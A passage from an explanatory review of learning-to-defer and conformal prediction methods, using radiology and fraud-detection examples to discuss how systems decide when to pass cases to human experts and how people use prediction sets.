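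As in separate training, the classifier learns to label every film, whether or not a radiologist will take it. If the labels and the experts have separate networks, the hospital can train them one after the other. With a flexible model, better estimates probably help more than specialisation. But if the model is limited to straight lines, as in the two-group example, training would again produce the compromise. The guarantee that Montreuil and colleagues prove does not cover that case, because it compares the system with the best possible rule, not the best rule a limited model can represent.

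### Choosing advice and combining answers

A system that can also obtain advice for the expert, such as an earlier scan, has to learn to choose both the expert and the advice. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* proves that training the system by multiplying a loss for the choice of expert by a loss for the choice of advice can lead it to select the wrong expert.

Suppose the expected costs, including fees, are as follows.

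| | Without advice | With advice | Best available cost | Value that the product loss compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Expert 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The system should choose expert 1 without advice. But one common version of the product loss compares the experts by 2√(cost without advice × cost with advice). This favours expert 2 because expert 1 has a high cost with advice, even though the system would never use that option.

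Scoring every pair of expert and advice is consistent, but it makes poor use of the data when the hospital can afford advice for only some of the training cases. The paper's alternative relies on a reference expert whose unaided answer is available for every case. Suppose this expert is wrong on 20% of cases. A second expert, who sees the earlier scan, is wrong on 10% of the cases the reference expert gets right and 60% of the cases the reference expert gets wrong. The second expert's overall error rate is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20%. The system learns the three rates separately, so even cases without a scan help to estimate the reference expert's error rate.

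In another extension, *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), the system can answer by itself, defer to one expert, or combine its own probabilities with one expert's label. With three experts, this gives seven options. One network gives each option a probability, and training minimises the average of the options' losses, weighted by those probabilities.

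On its own, this training produces a system that sends almost every case to a human, because the experts are usually more accurate than the model. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a penalty whenever coverage is below a target, and increase its weight as training goes on. They found that a system trained for 20% coverage and one trained for 60% gave different curves of accuracy against coverage when they varied the thresholds after training. A hospital that expects to defer most of its films may do better to train a system for that workload than to adjust one trained for a different workload.

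On six datasets, three of them with labels from real experts, Zhang and colleagues' system was more accurate than earlier methods at the same coverage. The training data had no independently verified labels, so they trained the system on a consensus computed from the experts' labels and the classifier's own predictions. If most of the experts make the same mistake, the system learns to treat it as the right answer.

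## What if the human's accuracy is unknown, varied or changing?

A system that defers needs an estimate of the radiologist's accuracy, h(x), but an error in that estimate does harm only if it changes who labels the film. Suppose the model's accuracy, m(x), is 80% on one kind of film and the hospital believes the radiologist's is 85%, so the system defers. Deferring is still the best decision if the radiologist's true accuracy is 95%, or even 81%. If it is 70%, the system should have kept these films, and deferring causes ten extra errors for every 100 films. In general, giving a film to the wrong party raises the chance of an error by |h(x) − m(x)|.

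This cost is never larger than the error in the estimate. The decision is wrong only if the estimate and the true h(x) lie on opposite sides of m(x), so the true value must be closer to m(x) than to the estimate. Here the estimate is off by 15 points and the loss is 10. Close contests are the easiest to misjudge, but misjudging them costs little. (If the hospital has also misjudged m(x), the two errors can add up.)

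With few labels, large mistakes are likely. Suppose the 85% comes from 40 old films, of which the radiologist read 34 correctly. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 71% to 93%. The model's 80% is well inside that range, so 40 films are too few to decide whether the radiologist or the model should read this kind of film. The radiologist would have to stay 85% accurate over about 250 films before the lower end of the interval passed 80%. If the radiologist led by 2.5 points instead of five, it would take about 1,000 films. The hospital also needs such a record for each kind of film and each radiologist.

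The rejector is harder to learn when the radiologist is good, because it learns where not to defer only from films the radiologist misreads. Mozannar and Sontag prove an upper limit on the extra errors a system makes when it learns from limited data. The limit includes a term for learning the rejector from just n × e / 2 films, where n is the number of training films and e is the human's error rate. With 1,000 films and a radiologist who misreads 5%, that is 25 films. Mozannar and Sontag take this as evidence that learning to defer needs more data than learning to abstain, though an upper limit on errors can't prove it.

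### Filling in missing labels

Hospitals often have many films with a known diagnosis but few that a particular radiologist has labelled. One remedy is to train a small model on those few, use it to predict whether the radiologist would have been right on the others, and then train the deferral system as if these predictions were observed results. The 2020 training loss makes this fairly easy because it depends only on whether the human is right, not on which wrong label the human gives.

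Mozannar and Sontag did this in their experiment with crowdworkers, where 5,000 training images had human labels and 50,000 did not. They also tried a version without filled-in labels, in which they trained the network on the 50,000 images and then adjusted it on the 5,000. This version reached 96.03% accuracy, compared with 96.29% with filled-in labels and 95.09% for separate training. Most of the improvement over separate training therefore did not depend on the filled-in labels, and the remaining quarter of a point is about the size of the variation between runs.

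In *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions*, Hemmer, Thede and colleagues (2023) generate the expert's missing answers, which developers can then use with various deferral algorithms. The researchers tested this method on one dataset with simulated experts and another with labels from real radiologists. A small number of human labels per category was enough for the combined system to beat both the model and the expert.

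Errors in filled-in labels carry over into the rejector. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, avoid fixing the labels in advance. Their system has a model of each expert as well as the classifier and the rejector, and it alternates between two steps:

1. Using the current models, estimate the probability of each answer that a missing expert might have given, and how much each party should count for each case.
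2. Retrain all the models on the real labels and on these estimates, weighted by their probabilities.

The guesses can improve as the models improve. Nguyen and colleagues tested the method after deleting some of the human labels at random. The scores below are the system's accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage. "Filled in beforehand" is the better of two methods that follow Hemmer and colleagues' approach.

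| Images and experts | Labels deleted | Not filled in | Filled in beforehand | Filled in during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, two simulated experts | 0% | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.4 |
| | 30% | 72.8 | 67.4 | 73.3 |
| | 70% | 67.7 | 66.5 | 71.2 |
| Chaoyang, two real experts | 0% | 89.5 | 89.5 | 89.5 |
| | 30% | 87.5 | 86.9 | 90.5 |
| | 70% | 87.1 | 87.1 | 88.4 |
| MiceBone, eight real experts | 0% | 79.6 | 79.6 | 79.6 |
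| | 30% | 79.7 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
| | 70% | 81.3 | 82.6 | 83.1 |

The newer method performed best throughout. On the CIFAR-100 photographs, filling in labels beforehand did worse than not filling them in. The simulated experts there made random mistakes in half of the broad categories, which breaks the assumption that a person gives similar answers to similar images.

On MiceBone, surprisingly, every method did at least as well after labels were removed. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this mainly to experts whose accuracy differed between the training and test images. With all the labels, the system that didn't fill in missing labels favoured the expert with the best training record. With 70% of the labels gone, a different expert had the best record, and relying on that person happened to work better on the test images. The extra labels had given a more precise estimate of the experts' training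 accuracy, but that accuracy didn't carry over to the test images.

Deleting labels at random also makes the problem easier than it is in practice. A hospital's chest specialist may have labelled only the difficult films, and a trainee only the easy ones, so a model of either one would have to make predictions about films quite unlike those it was trained on.

The hospital can also choose which missing labels to collect, an approach called active learning, instead of guessing them. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) derives an active learning scheme to find the boundary between the cases a person gets right and wrong with as few labels as possible. Suppose a radiologist reads every film correctly above some level of sharpness and misreads every film below it. Locating that level to within 1% of the films would take about 200 labels if the hospital chose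 films at random, but only seven if it always chose the film in the middle of the range still in doubt. Real radiologists don't have such a sharp boundary, so the reduction in labels would be smaller.

### A radiologist the system has never seen

All these methods need labels from the person who will take the cases. When a new radiologist joins the hospital, the system has no labels from that person, and the average accuracy of the existing staff may be a poor estimate of the new radiologist's.

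Tailor, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) use meta-learning, or learning how to learn, to train the rejector on many experts, so that it can assess a new one from a small sample of their work. They call this "learning to defer to a population". In each round of training, the rejector receives a few cases that one expert has labelled and must decide whether to defer a different case to the same expert. After training, a new radiologist, for example, can label a few films with known diagnoses, and the rejector uses those labels to decide when to defer to that radiologist, without retraining.

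Other radiologists' records help in estimating a new radiologist's accuracy. Suppose earlier radiologists were right on 85% of some kind of film, and were similar enough to one another that this average deserves as much weight as 20 of the newcomer's own readings. That is equivalent to 17 correct readings out of 20. The newcomer reads 12 of 20 correctly. The new record alone gives 60%, but the combined estimate is (17 + 12) / 40, or 72.5%. If the newcomer trained elsewhere and reads films quite differently, the old average pulls the estimate in the wrong direction.

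Later work reduces the labelling further. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) combines meta-learning with filled-in labels, so it needs only a few examples from each person. *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (2025) does not need experts to label the training images.

Another option is to avoid training a rejector. In *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?*, Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) list the labels that are still plausible given the model's output and pick the expert who is best at telling them apart. If the list contains pneumonia and fluid, the film goes to a radiologist who rarely confuses the two, even if a colleague has a better overall record. When staff change, the hospital only has to update its records of which labels each expert confuses. Those records can still contain few cases for each pair of labels. Five labels make ten pairs, so 40 films spread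 evenly would give four per pair.

### When the rejector is unsure

If the interval for the radiologist's accuracy runs from 71% to 93% and the model is right on 80% of cases, a system that outputs only "defer" doesn't show how weak the evidence for deferring is. In *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction*, Fang and Nalisnick (2026) let the rejector give a set or an interval instead of a single decision. The set can contain "answer", "defer" or both. They calibrate it on held-out cases by conformal prediction.

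When the set contains both options, the system can use what Fang and Nalisnick call abstention or consensus prediction. With abstention, the system gives no answer, and the hospital has to settle the case another way. With consensus prediction, the model and the radiologist both label the film, and the system answers if they agree.

Agreement between the model and the radiologist is weaker evidence that they are right if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each film has two possible labels, and the model is right on 80% of films and the radiologist on 85%. If their errors are independent, both are right on 68% of films and both are wrong on 3%, so they agree on 71% and are right on 96% of those. If they share more of their errors, so that both are wrong on 10% of films, they agree on 85% but are right on only 88% of those. In either case, the radiologist has to read every film that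 the rejector is unsure about, and someone else may have to read the ones on which the radiologist and the model disagree.

Fang and Nalisnick report safer decisions on tasks from image classification to hate speech detection. But conformal calibration assumes that new cases resemble the ones used to calibrate the rejector.

### Cases that have changed

A rejector trained on last year's cases may badly misestimate the accuracy of both the model and the human on this year's. In *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) argue that no single deferral rule suits both familiar and unfamiliar cases, so a system should switch between rules according to its uncertainty. In a 2024 thesis of the same title, Pearson tested two ways of switching between rules in fraud detection.

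One method makes the estimate of human accuracy more cautious as cases become less familiar. A score between 0 and 1 measures how closely a case resembles past ones. At 1, the system uses its estimate for this case, and at 0, it uses the person's overall average. Scores in between blend the two on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the rejector estimates that an analyst is right 97% of the time on cases like this, but the analyst's overall average is 80% and the familiarity score is only 0.1. The blended estimate is 83%.

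The other method switches completely to a different rule when a case is unfamiliar. For each possible label, it checks whether the case is similar enough to past cases with that label. If the case resembles neither past frauds nor past legitimate cases, the list of plausible labels is empty, and the method sends the case to a human with a good average record. It uses ordinary deferral for all other cases.

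Pearson used an artificial dataset of a million bank account applications, modelled on real ones. A separate alert model flagged about 29,000 of them, 12% of which were fraudulent, and the deferral systems handled only these. Simulated analysts took 40% of the cases. Pearson added random noise to 20% of the test cases to imitate change. The table gives the cost per 100 cases, where a missed fraud costs 1 and a wrongly declined customer costs 0.056.

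| Distortion | Ordinary deferral | Rejector for unfamiliar cases only | Blended estimate | Switching | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical features only | 5.07 | 5.36 | 4.93 | 5.06 | 5.25 |
| All features, low | 5.55 | 5.39 | 5.17 | 5.18 | 5.70 |
| All features, high | 5.89 | 5.75 | 5.48 | 4.83 | 6.08 |

Switching did best under heavy distortion because heavily distorted cases are easy to recognise. Across a wider set of 500 scenarios, ordinary deferral beat the simple rejector about 94% of the time when distortion was light and analysts could take many cases. Under medium and heavy distortion, the rejector did better about 78% of the time. This reversal supports the argument for switching.

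The costs themselves are less impressive. The five strategies don't include the simplest alternative, which is to decline every flagged application. If 12% of flagged applications in the test month were fraudulent, as usual, declining them all would wrongly turn away 88 customers in every 100, at a cost of 88 × 0.056, or about 4.9. Only one figure in the table is clearly lower. Declining them all does so well because Pearson derived the 0.056 from the alert model's threshold, so by that model's estimates every flagged application was already worth declining.

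The experiment also used simulated analysts, with a formula based on the application's features and the alert model's score deciding when an analyst erred. The results therefore can't show whether real analysts would adapt to unfamiliar applications, and the argument for sending such applications to people is that people can adapt to them.

### Limited staff

When workloads are limited, a wrong estimate of one person's accuracy can also affect cases that go to somebody else. Suppose two radiologists can each take one more film, and their chances of being right are as follows.

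| | Radiologist A | Radiologist B |
|---|---|---|
| Film 1 | 95% | 90% |
| Film 2 | 94% | 70% |

If the system takes the films in order and picks the better reader each time, A gets film 1 and B gets film 2, for 0.35 expected errors. Giving film 1 to B and film 2 to A reduces that to 0.16. But if the 70% estimate of B's accuracy on film 2 is too low, and B is right on 95% of films like it, the original assignment is better, with 0.10 expected errors.

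*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) applies the same idea to whole teams. It predicts each person's chance of error, then assigns all the cases together at the lowest total cost using constraint programming, which searches for the best solution within fixed limits. Each training case needs a label from only one person. The tests used teams of nine simulated fraud analysts, each with a separate workload limit. Pearson adapted this approach to cases that arrive in batches, since a hospital or bank rarely has a whole month's cases at once.

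Nguyen and colleagues instead build the desired workloads into training. They had tried adding a penalty for missing a coverage target, as other researchers do, but found it hard to control. With a 20% target on CIFAR-100, the system answered nothing at one penalty weight and everything at a larger one.

Nguyen and colleagues also worry about overloading the best reader. They cite a radiologist who made a misdiagnosis on a day with 162 cases, when the average was 50. On the Chaoyang images, with the model answering about a quarter, an unrestricted system sent 46% of all images to the expert who was right 99% of the time. Splitting the work evenly among the experts cut that share to 26% and lowered the system's accuracy from 97.4% to 96.4%. Nguyen and colleagues consider this a small loss, but it raised the error rate by about two-fifths, from 2.6% to 3.65%. On MiceBone, where the best record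 in training was a poor guide, splitting the work evenly improved accuracy.

### What the system never finds out

Once a system is running, its choices about which cases to defer determine what data it collects about the human. If the radiologist labels only the deferred films, the hospital gets no new evidence about the radiologist's accuracy on the rest. It won't find out if the radiologist improves on those films, or if a replacement is better at them.

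An underestimate of the radiologist's accuracy can therefore persist, while an overestimate gets corrected. Suppose the radiologist is right on 90% of some kind of film and the model on 80%, and the system estimates the radiologist's accuracy from ten films. There is a 7% chance that the radiologist gets seven or fewer of them right. The system then stops deferring this kind of film, so the estimate never changes and the hospital loses ten correct diagnoses per 100 films indefinitely. If the estimate is too high instead, the system keeps deferring, and the new labels bring the estimate down.

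To correct both kinds of mistake, the system has to pass on a random sample of the films it would otherwise keep. In the earlier example of a hospital with 1,000 films, the model was right on 98% of the 600 films of kind E and the radiologist on 96%. Passing on 2% of these 600, or 12 films, would add only about 0.24 errors, but collecting 250 labels at this rate would take about 21,000 films in total. The radiologist could instead label the sampled films while the model's answer stands, which would take time but add no errors. In practice, though, staff could hardly let the model's answer stand if the radiologist found a tumour it had missed.

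Random assignment only helps if the correct answer later becomes known. When a bank declines an application, it never learns whether the applicant would have committed fraud, whoever made the decision. Leitão and colleagues write that learning to defer has requirements that are often impossible to meet, including correct labels that are independent of the human decision-makers.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) analyses a system that learns as it goes. For each case, it sees the features and which experts are available, chooses a label or an expert, and finds out only whether that choice was right. Usually it takes the option that looks best, but with a small probability it chooses at random. It gives the results of random choices extra weight to make up for their rarity.

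The system's regret is the number of extra errors (or their equivalent in cost) it makes compared with the best fixed rule in hindsight. After T cases, regret grows no faster than T^(2/3) on average, so regret per case shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/3). Halving this bound on regret per case takes eight times as many cases. Under a stronger condition on the scores, regret grows no faster than √T, and halving the bound takes only four times as many.

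The proof covers only rules that score each option with a weighted sum of the features, and it assumes that one such rule achieves the lowest possible training loss on every case. It allows experts to improve or tire, as long as the features contain the information the rule needs to follow the change. If the only such information is the case number, a weighted sum could track a steady decline but would miss a sudden one. Low regret also means little if every fixed rule of this kind performs poorly.

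The random choices would be hard to accept in a hospital. When the system chooses at random, it is equally likely to pick any label or available expert, so with five labels and two radiologists, five-sevenths of the random choices would be random diagnoses. A hospital that eventually learns the true diagnosis doesn't need random diagnoses, because it can check the model's label afterwards. It has to randomise only which films the radiologists see.

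### Guarantees and simulated experts

The methods with proofs and those with tests on real people overlap very little.

| Method | What the proof covers | Experts or data in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Filled-in labels (Mozannar and Sontag) | The training loss, if the human labels are real | A composite of real crowdworkers |
| Labels filled in during training (Nguyen and colleagues) | No limit on the system's errors | Simulated experts and real ones |
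| Switching by familiarity (Pearson) | How often the list of labels contains the true one, as data grows | Simulated analysts |
| Online learning (Dang and colleagues) | Regret against the best fixed rule | Synthetic and real-world datasets |

An assignment of cases under a workload limit is optimal only for the estimates used to make it. Charusaie and Samadi prove that, for n recorded cases with known outcomes, ranking the cases by the difference between the model's loss and the human's gives the best fixed assignment. A randomised rule can improve on it by at most 1/n. The result does not apply to new cases, because the hospital has to predict those losses.

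Researchers use simulated experts because real ones are expensive. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2023), who made the fraud detection dataset *FiFAR* for research on deferral, say that the limits of public datasets have significantly hindered the development of deferral algorithms. But simulated experts often have weaknesses that are easy to learn. If one knows five categories of photograph and guesses on the other five, its accuracy depends entirely on what is in the picture, and this pattern stays the same in the test. The eight real experts in MiceBone were each right on roughly 80% to 85% of images, and their ranking was unstable. At low coverage, every system that Nguyen and colleagues tried on MiceBone did worse than the best single expert.

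### Accuracy measured against other people

Tests with real experts have a different weakness. The "correct" answer often comes from other experts, so an expert's measured accuracy partly reflects agreement with colleagues. In the chest X-ray dataset CheXpert, a program extracted the training labels from radiologists' written reports, and panels of radiologists labelled the validation and test films.

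Judging humans against labels they helped produce can reverse the decision to defer. Suppose each film has two possible labels, three radiologists are each right on 80% of films, the model is right on 85%, and all their errors are independent. The model should keep the films. But the hospital has no independent diagnoses, so it takes the majority vote of the three radiologists as the truth.

| | Truly right | Agrees with a panel that includes the radiologist | Agrees with a panel of three others |
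|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 80% | 84% | 74% |
| Model | 85% | 78% | 78% |

Each radiologist's vote counts toward the panel's answer, so each looks more accurate than they are. The model looks less accurate than it is, because the panel is wrong on about 10% of films and usually counts the model's correct answers on those films as errors. The hospital would conclude that the radiologist is six points more accurate and defer to them, adding five errors per 100 films.

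Comparing the radiologist and the model against a panel of three other radiologists ranks the two correctly, although it underestimates the accuracy of both. This works only if the panel's errors are independent of the radiologist's. Radiologists who trained together may miss the same faint tumours, and those misses would then be counted as correct. A biopsy or a later scan would be a more reliable check, but patients usually have one only if somebody already suspected a problem.

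## Can the machine narrow the choices instead of passing the case on?

Deferring a case discards whatever the model has inferred from the film. A model that cannot choose between pneumonia and fluid may still be able to rule out the other three labels. A prediction set keeps that information by giving the radiologist a list of the labels that are still plausible. The usual way to build the list is conformal prediction, set out by Vovk and colleagues in 2005, which works with any classifier, calibrated or not.

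### Building a list from nine old films

The most common version is split conformal prediction, which Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. It requires a trained classifier and a batch of films with known diagnoses that were not used in training. The hospital also chooses an error level, α, the share of films whose list may leave out the true label. Suppose the hospital has nine films in the batch and sets α at 0.2.

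1. For each old film, take the probability that the model gave to the true label and subtract it from 1. This is the film's score, and a high score means that the model did badly.
2. Sort the scores. Here they are 0.03, 0.07, 0.12, 0.19, 0.28, 0.40, 0.55, 0.76 and 0.94.
3. Multiply the number of films plus one by 1 − α, and round up if necessary. Here 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the eighth smallest score, 0.76, is the cut-off.
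4. For a new film, list every label whose score would be 0.76 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 24%.

For the film with 62% for pneumonia, 25% for fluid and 8% for a mass, the list contains pneumonia and fluid. If the hospital lowered α to 0.1, the cut-off would be the ninth score, 0.94, and the list would also include the mass.

To see why this works, imagine adding the new film's score to the nine. Nobody can calculate it yet, because it depends on the true label. But if the new film is the same sort of film as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the order. In eight of those places the score is no higher than 0.76, so the true label is on the list. This guarantee holds however good or bad the model is, though a poor model has to give longer lists.

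Nine films are too few for an error level of 5%. Step 3 would require the tenth smallest of nine scores, which does not exist, so every list would have to contain every label. An error level of 5% requires at least 19 films.

### What the guarantee covers

In conformal prediction, "coverage" means the chance that a list contains the true label. This is a third meaning of the word, unrelated to the share of cases that a model answers itself.

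The 80% is an average over new films and over all the batches of old films that the hospital might have drawn, but the hospital draws only one batch. With nine films in the batch, there is about a 20% chance that the lists will contain the true label less than 70% of the time. With 999 films, the lists will usually contain it at a rate within 2.5 points of 80%.

The 80% guarantee is also an average over patients, so lists that often leave out the true label for children can still meet the target if they include it often enough for adults. Hullman and colleagues complain that applied papers sometimes describe conformal lists as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. No method can guarantee 80% for each individual film without assumptions about how the data arise. Some methods can guarantee it for groups that the hospital names beforehand, but they need more data.

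Finally, the old and new films have to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probabilities. A new scanner or a flu epidemic could break this condition, and far more than 20% of the lists could then omit the true label.

### Between automation and deferral

At the 24% cut-off, a film to which the model gives 95% for "normal" gets a list of one label. If the radiologist has to choose from the list, the model has in effect made the decision. If the model instead gives the five labels 22%, 21%, 20%, 19% and 18%, none reaches the cut-off and the list is empty. An empty list can't contain the right label, so the hospital can offer all five labels instead, which amounts to deferral.

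Lists of two, three or four labels fall in between. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) notes that for some models and data, the best lists contain either one label or all of them. In those cases, the system divides the films as a deferral system would, but it saves the radiologist time only if the hospital stops showing them the films with one-label lists.

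### Making the radiologist choose from the list

Straitouri and colleagues require the person to pick a label from the list. Someone who may ignore the list has to judge when to do so, a difficulty people also face when a program displays a single answer. When the person must pick from the list, the system's accuracy is the chance that the list contains the true label multiplied by the chance that the person then picks it. Shortening the lists makes them less likely to contain the true label but usually makes the person more likely to pick it when they do.

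Suppose a radiologist who is right on 80% of films when working alone reads 1,000 films at various error levels.

| Error level | Lists containing the true label | Share of these the radiologist gets right | Correct answers | Right alone, wrong with the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (all labels listed) | 1,000 | 80% | 800 | 0 |
| 1% | 990 | 88% | 871 | 6 |
| 5% | 950 | 94% | 893 | 30 |
| 15% | 850 | 98% | 833 | 90 |

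The hospital should choose 5%. A more accurate radiologist would do better with longer lists, because they gain less when wrong labels are removed and lose more when the right one is missing.

To find the best level, Straitouri and colleagues have a computer try every possible cut-off, since a batch of m old films allows only m different ones. For each cut-off, the computer predicts how the radiologist would choose from the resulting lists, using a record of how often the radiologist, working alone, gives each label to films with each true diagnosis. Suppose the radiologist calls 70% of true pneumonias "pneumonia", 15% "fluid" and 15% something else. If the list contains only pneumonia and fluid, the predicted chance of a correct answer is 70/85, or 82%. This assumes that removing some labels doesn't change the ratios between the radiologist's chances of choosing the others.

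Tuning the error level α rules out the usual average guarantee, which requires the hospital to fix α without looking at the old films' scores. Straitouri and colleagues instead rely on a bound that holds with high probability for the particular batch. In simulations based on real people's labels, their system reduced errors by over 72% compared with the classifier alone and by about 80% compared with the person alone. But those people had labelled the images without lists. The simulations used the formula for proportional choice to predict what they would pick from a list, so they could not test whether people actually choose that way.

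The last column of the table shows how many patients the lists harm. At the 5% level, the true label is missing from 50 lists, and the radiologist alone would have been right on 30 of those films. The hospital gains 93 correct diagnoses overall, but 30 patients get a wrong diagnosis that they would otherwise have avoided.

Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, show how to cap the number of such patients. They assume that a person who picks the true label from a long list would also have picked it from any shorter list that contained it. Harm then occurs only when the list leaves out the true label and the person would have chosen it unaided, so the hospital can estimate harm from the radiologist's unaided answers. Nobody can verify the assumption, because a person who has already judged a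 film can't judge it afresh with a different list. They found a trade-off between accuracy and harm in data from two studies of real people. In the table, a hospital that allowed harm to at most ten patients in 1,000 would have to use the 1% level and give up 22 correct diagnoses.

### Forced choice against free choice

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested whether people do better when they can overrule a bad list in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people recruited online, who sorted 1,200 distorted photographs into 16 everyday categories. Some people could pick only from the list, while others could also click "Other" and pick any of the remaining categories. People without lists were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier was right 84.8% of the time.

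Forced choice gave higher accuracy than free choice at every competitive error level. De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, explain that people with free choice always gave fewer correct answers when the list lacked the true label than wrong answers when the list contained it. This comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because many of the wrong answers may have been other labels on the list, which forced choice would not have prevented. Only the errors people made by choosing a label outside a list that contained the right answer count against free choice.

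The participants could judge only from the photograph, which the classifier also had. A radiologist who knows that the patient has had lung cancer has better reasons to choose an answer outside the list, so free choice might work better in a hospital. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call for studies with doctors and mention the expense, since theirs cost £7,150 without any experts.

The same study replaced the formula for how people choose with a method that learns the best cut-off from their answers. The method starts with the middle cut-off. If the person picks the true label, the method counts this as a correct answer for every shorter list that contains the label. If they miss it although it was listed, the method counts this as a wrong answer for every longer list. Each answer settles the outcome for at least half of the remaining cut-offs. With 120 old images there are 120 cut-offs,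 and about seven answers are enough to get one outcome for each, instead of 120. People were more accurate with the resulting cut-off than with the one chosen by the formula. The method relies on the same unverifiable assumption as the estimate of harm, although people were more accurate on average with shorter lists that contained the true label, except on very easy images.

### When the best list leaves out the likeliest label

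Conformal lists always add labels in order of the model's probability, from most to least likely. If the model gives pneumonia a higher probability than fluid, a list may contain pneumonia alone or both, but never fluid without pneumonia. De Toni and colleagues show that this can be a mistake, using an example that is easily adapted to X-rays.

Suppose that, for a certain kind of film, the true diagnosis is pneumonia 40% of the time, fluid 35% and a mass 25%, and that the model's estimated probabilities match these rates. The radiologist, working alone, answers as follows.

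| True diagnosis | Says pneumonia | Says fluid | Says mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Fluid | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Mass | 40% | 0% | 60% |

The radiologist never confuses fluid with a mass, but can't recognise pneumonia and often sees it where it is absent. If the list contains all three labels, the radiologist is right on

0.4 × 1/3 + 0.35 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.49

of these films. With pneumonia and fluid the figure is 0.41, and with pneumonia alone it is 0.40. No other conformal list is possible. But if the list contains only fluid and mass, the radiologist gets every case of either one right, for an accuracy of 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60.

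This list beats both the radiologist and the model, but guarantees a wrong diagnosis for every patient with pneumonia, the largest group. Few hospitals would accept that, so maximising average accuracy can be a poor goal. The example also shows that the best list depends on which labels the person confuses, information that a conformal list doesn't use.

With five labels there are only 31 possible lists, so a computer can check them all. With many labels there are too many lists to check, and De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the best one is NP-hard. Their proof starts from an older problem, which is to decide whether a network of points, some of them joined by lines, contains a group of k points that are all joined to one another. They make each point a label, give all the labels equal probability, and assume that the person confuses two labels only when no line joins their points.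 If k points are all joined, the person never confuses their labels, so a list of those labels has an accuracy of k divided by the total number of labels. A fast method for finding the best list would therefore also solve the older problem, which computer scientists believe has no fast solution. Even finding a list reasonably close to the best is hard in the worst case.

They offer a faster method that usually works. For each k, it takes the k most probable labels and builds a list by repeatedly adding the label that most improves the person's estimated accuracy. It keeps the best list it finds. By that estimate, its list is never worse than a conformal one, and in simulations it was nearly optimal. In the X-ray example, though, it would do no better than a conformal list. It begins with pneumonia, the best single label, and never removes a label, so the best list it finds is all three labels,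 at 0.49.

### What people did with the lists

*On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (Babbar, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) reports an early experiment with 120 people. Participants did better with conformal lists than with the model's top label alone. Because some lists were too long to be useful, Babbar and colleagues also built a system that defers some images to the person without a list and gives lists for the rest. They proved that deferring can shorten the remaining lists, and participants rated these lists as more useful.

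*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) later doubts the gain in accuracy, objecting that the experimenters picked images by hand to highlight cases where the top label was wrong or where deferral had shortened the lists. The test images therefore no longer resembled the calibration images, so the guarantee did not apply. A comparison with 15 people per group was also too small to detect a difference in accuracy reliably.

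Cresswell and colleagues registered their plan in advance and randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks. People named household objects photographed from odd angles and shown for about a fifth of a second, named the emotion in a Reddit comment, or said what kind of thing a highlighted name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. They were also randomly assigned to get no list, a list of the model's top three labels, or a conformal list. The two kinds of list contained the true label about equally often, and the program told people how often that was. People could choose a label that was not on the list.

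Participants were more accurate with conformal lists than with top-three lists on all three tasks. The differences were 0.4 to 0.7 times the standard deviation among participants, a medium-sized effect. The comparison with the model was less favorable.

| Task | Average length of conformal list | Model's accuracy alone | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.68 | 83.3% | People with conformal lists |
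| Emotions | 2.49 | 67.2% | Model alone |
| Names | 1.82 | 91.1% | Model alone |

On the emotions task, people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal lists and 55.4% with top-three lists. Letting the model decide would have been eight points more accurate than giving people conformal lists. On the objects task, people were more accurate than the model even without help.

Conformal lists helped most when they contained a single label, and those cases accounted for much of the benefit. In a follow-up on the emotions task, a less efficient way of building the lists raised their average length from 2.49 to 2.77 labels, and accuracy fell to 56.9%. No group saw only the model's top label, so the experiment can't show whether lists are better than a single suggestion.

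People with conformal lists chose from them at a rate close to the stated chance that the list contained the true label. On the objects task, for instance, the rate was 95% and the stated chance was 94%. They may still have gone outside the list at the wrong times. The model was especially poor at recognising bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and phones, and on those objects people with lists tended to do worse than people without.

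*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) did include the single suggestion. Its 600 participants each labelled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 categories. A quarter of them had no help. The others saw either the model's top label, its top ten labels or a conformal list, and all of them could search for other labels. Twelve of each person's photographs were heavily blurred or covered with artificial snow or frost, unlike anything in the calibration data. Images counted as "hard" if the model gave the true label a low probability.

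| Images | Average length of conformal list | Accuracy with top label | With top ten | With conformal list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, distorted | 17 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Hard, undistorted, shorter lists | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
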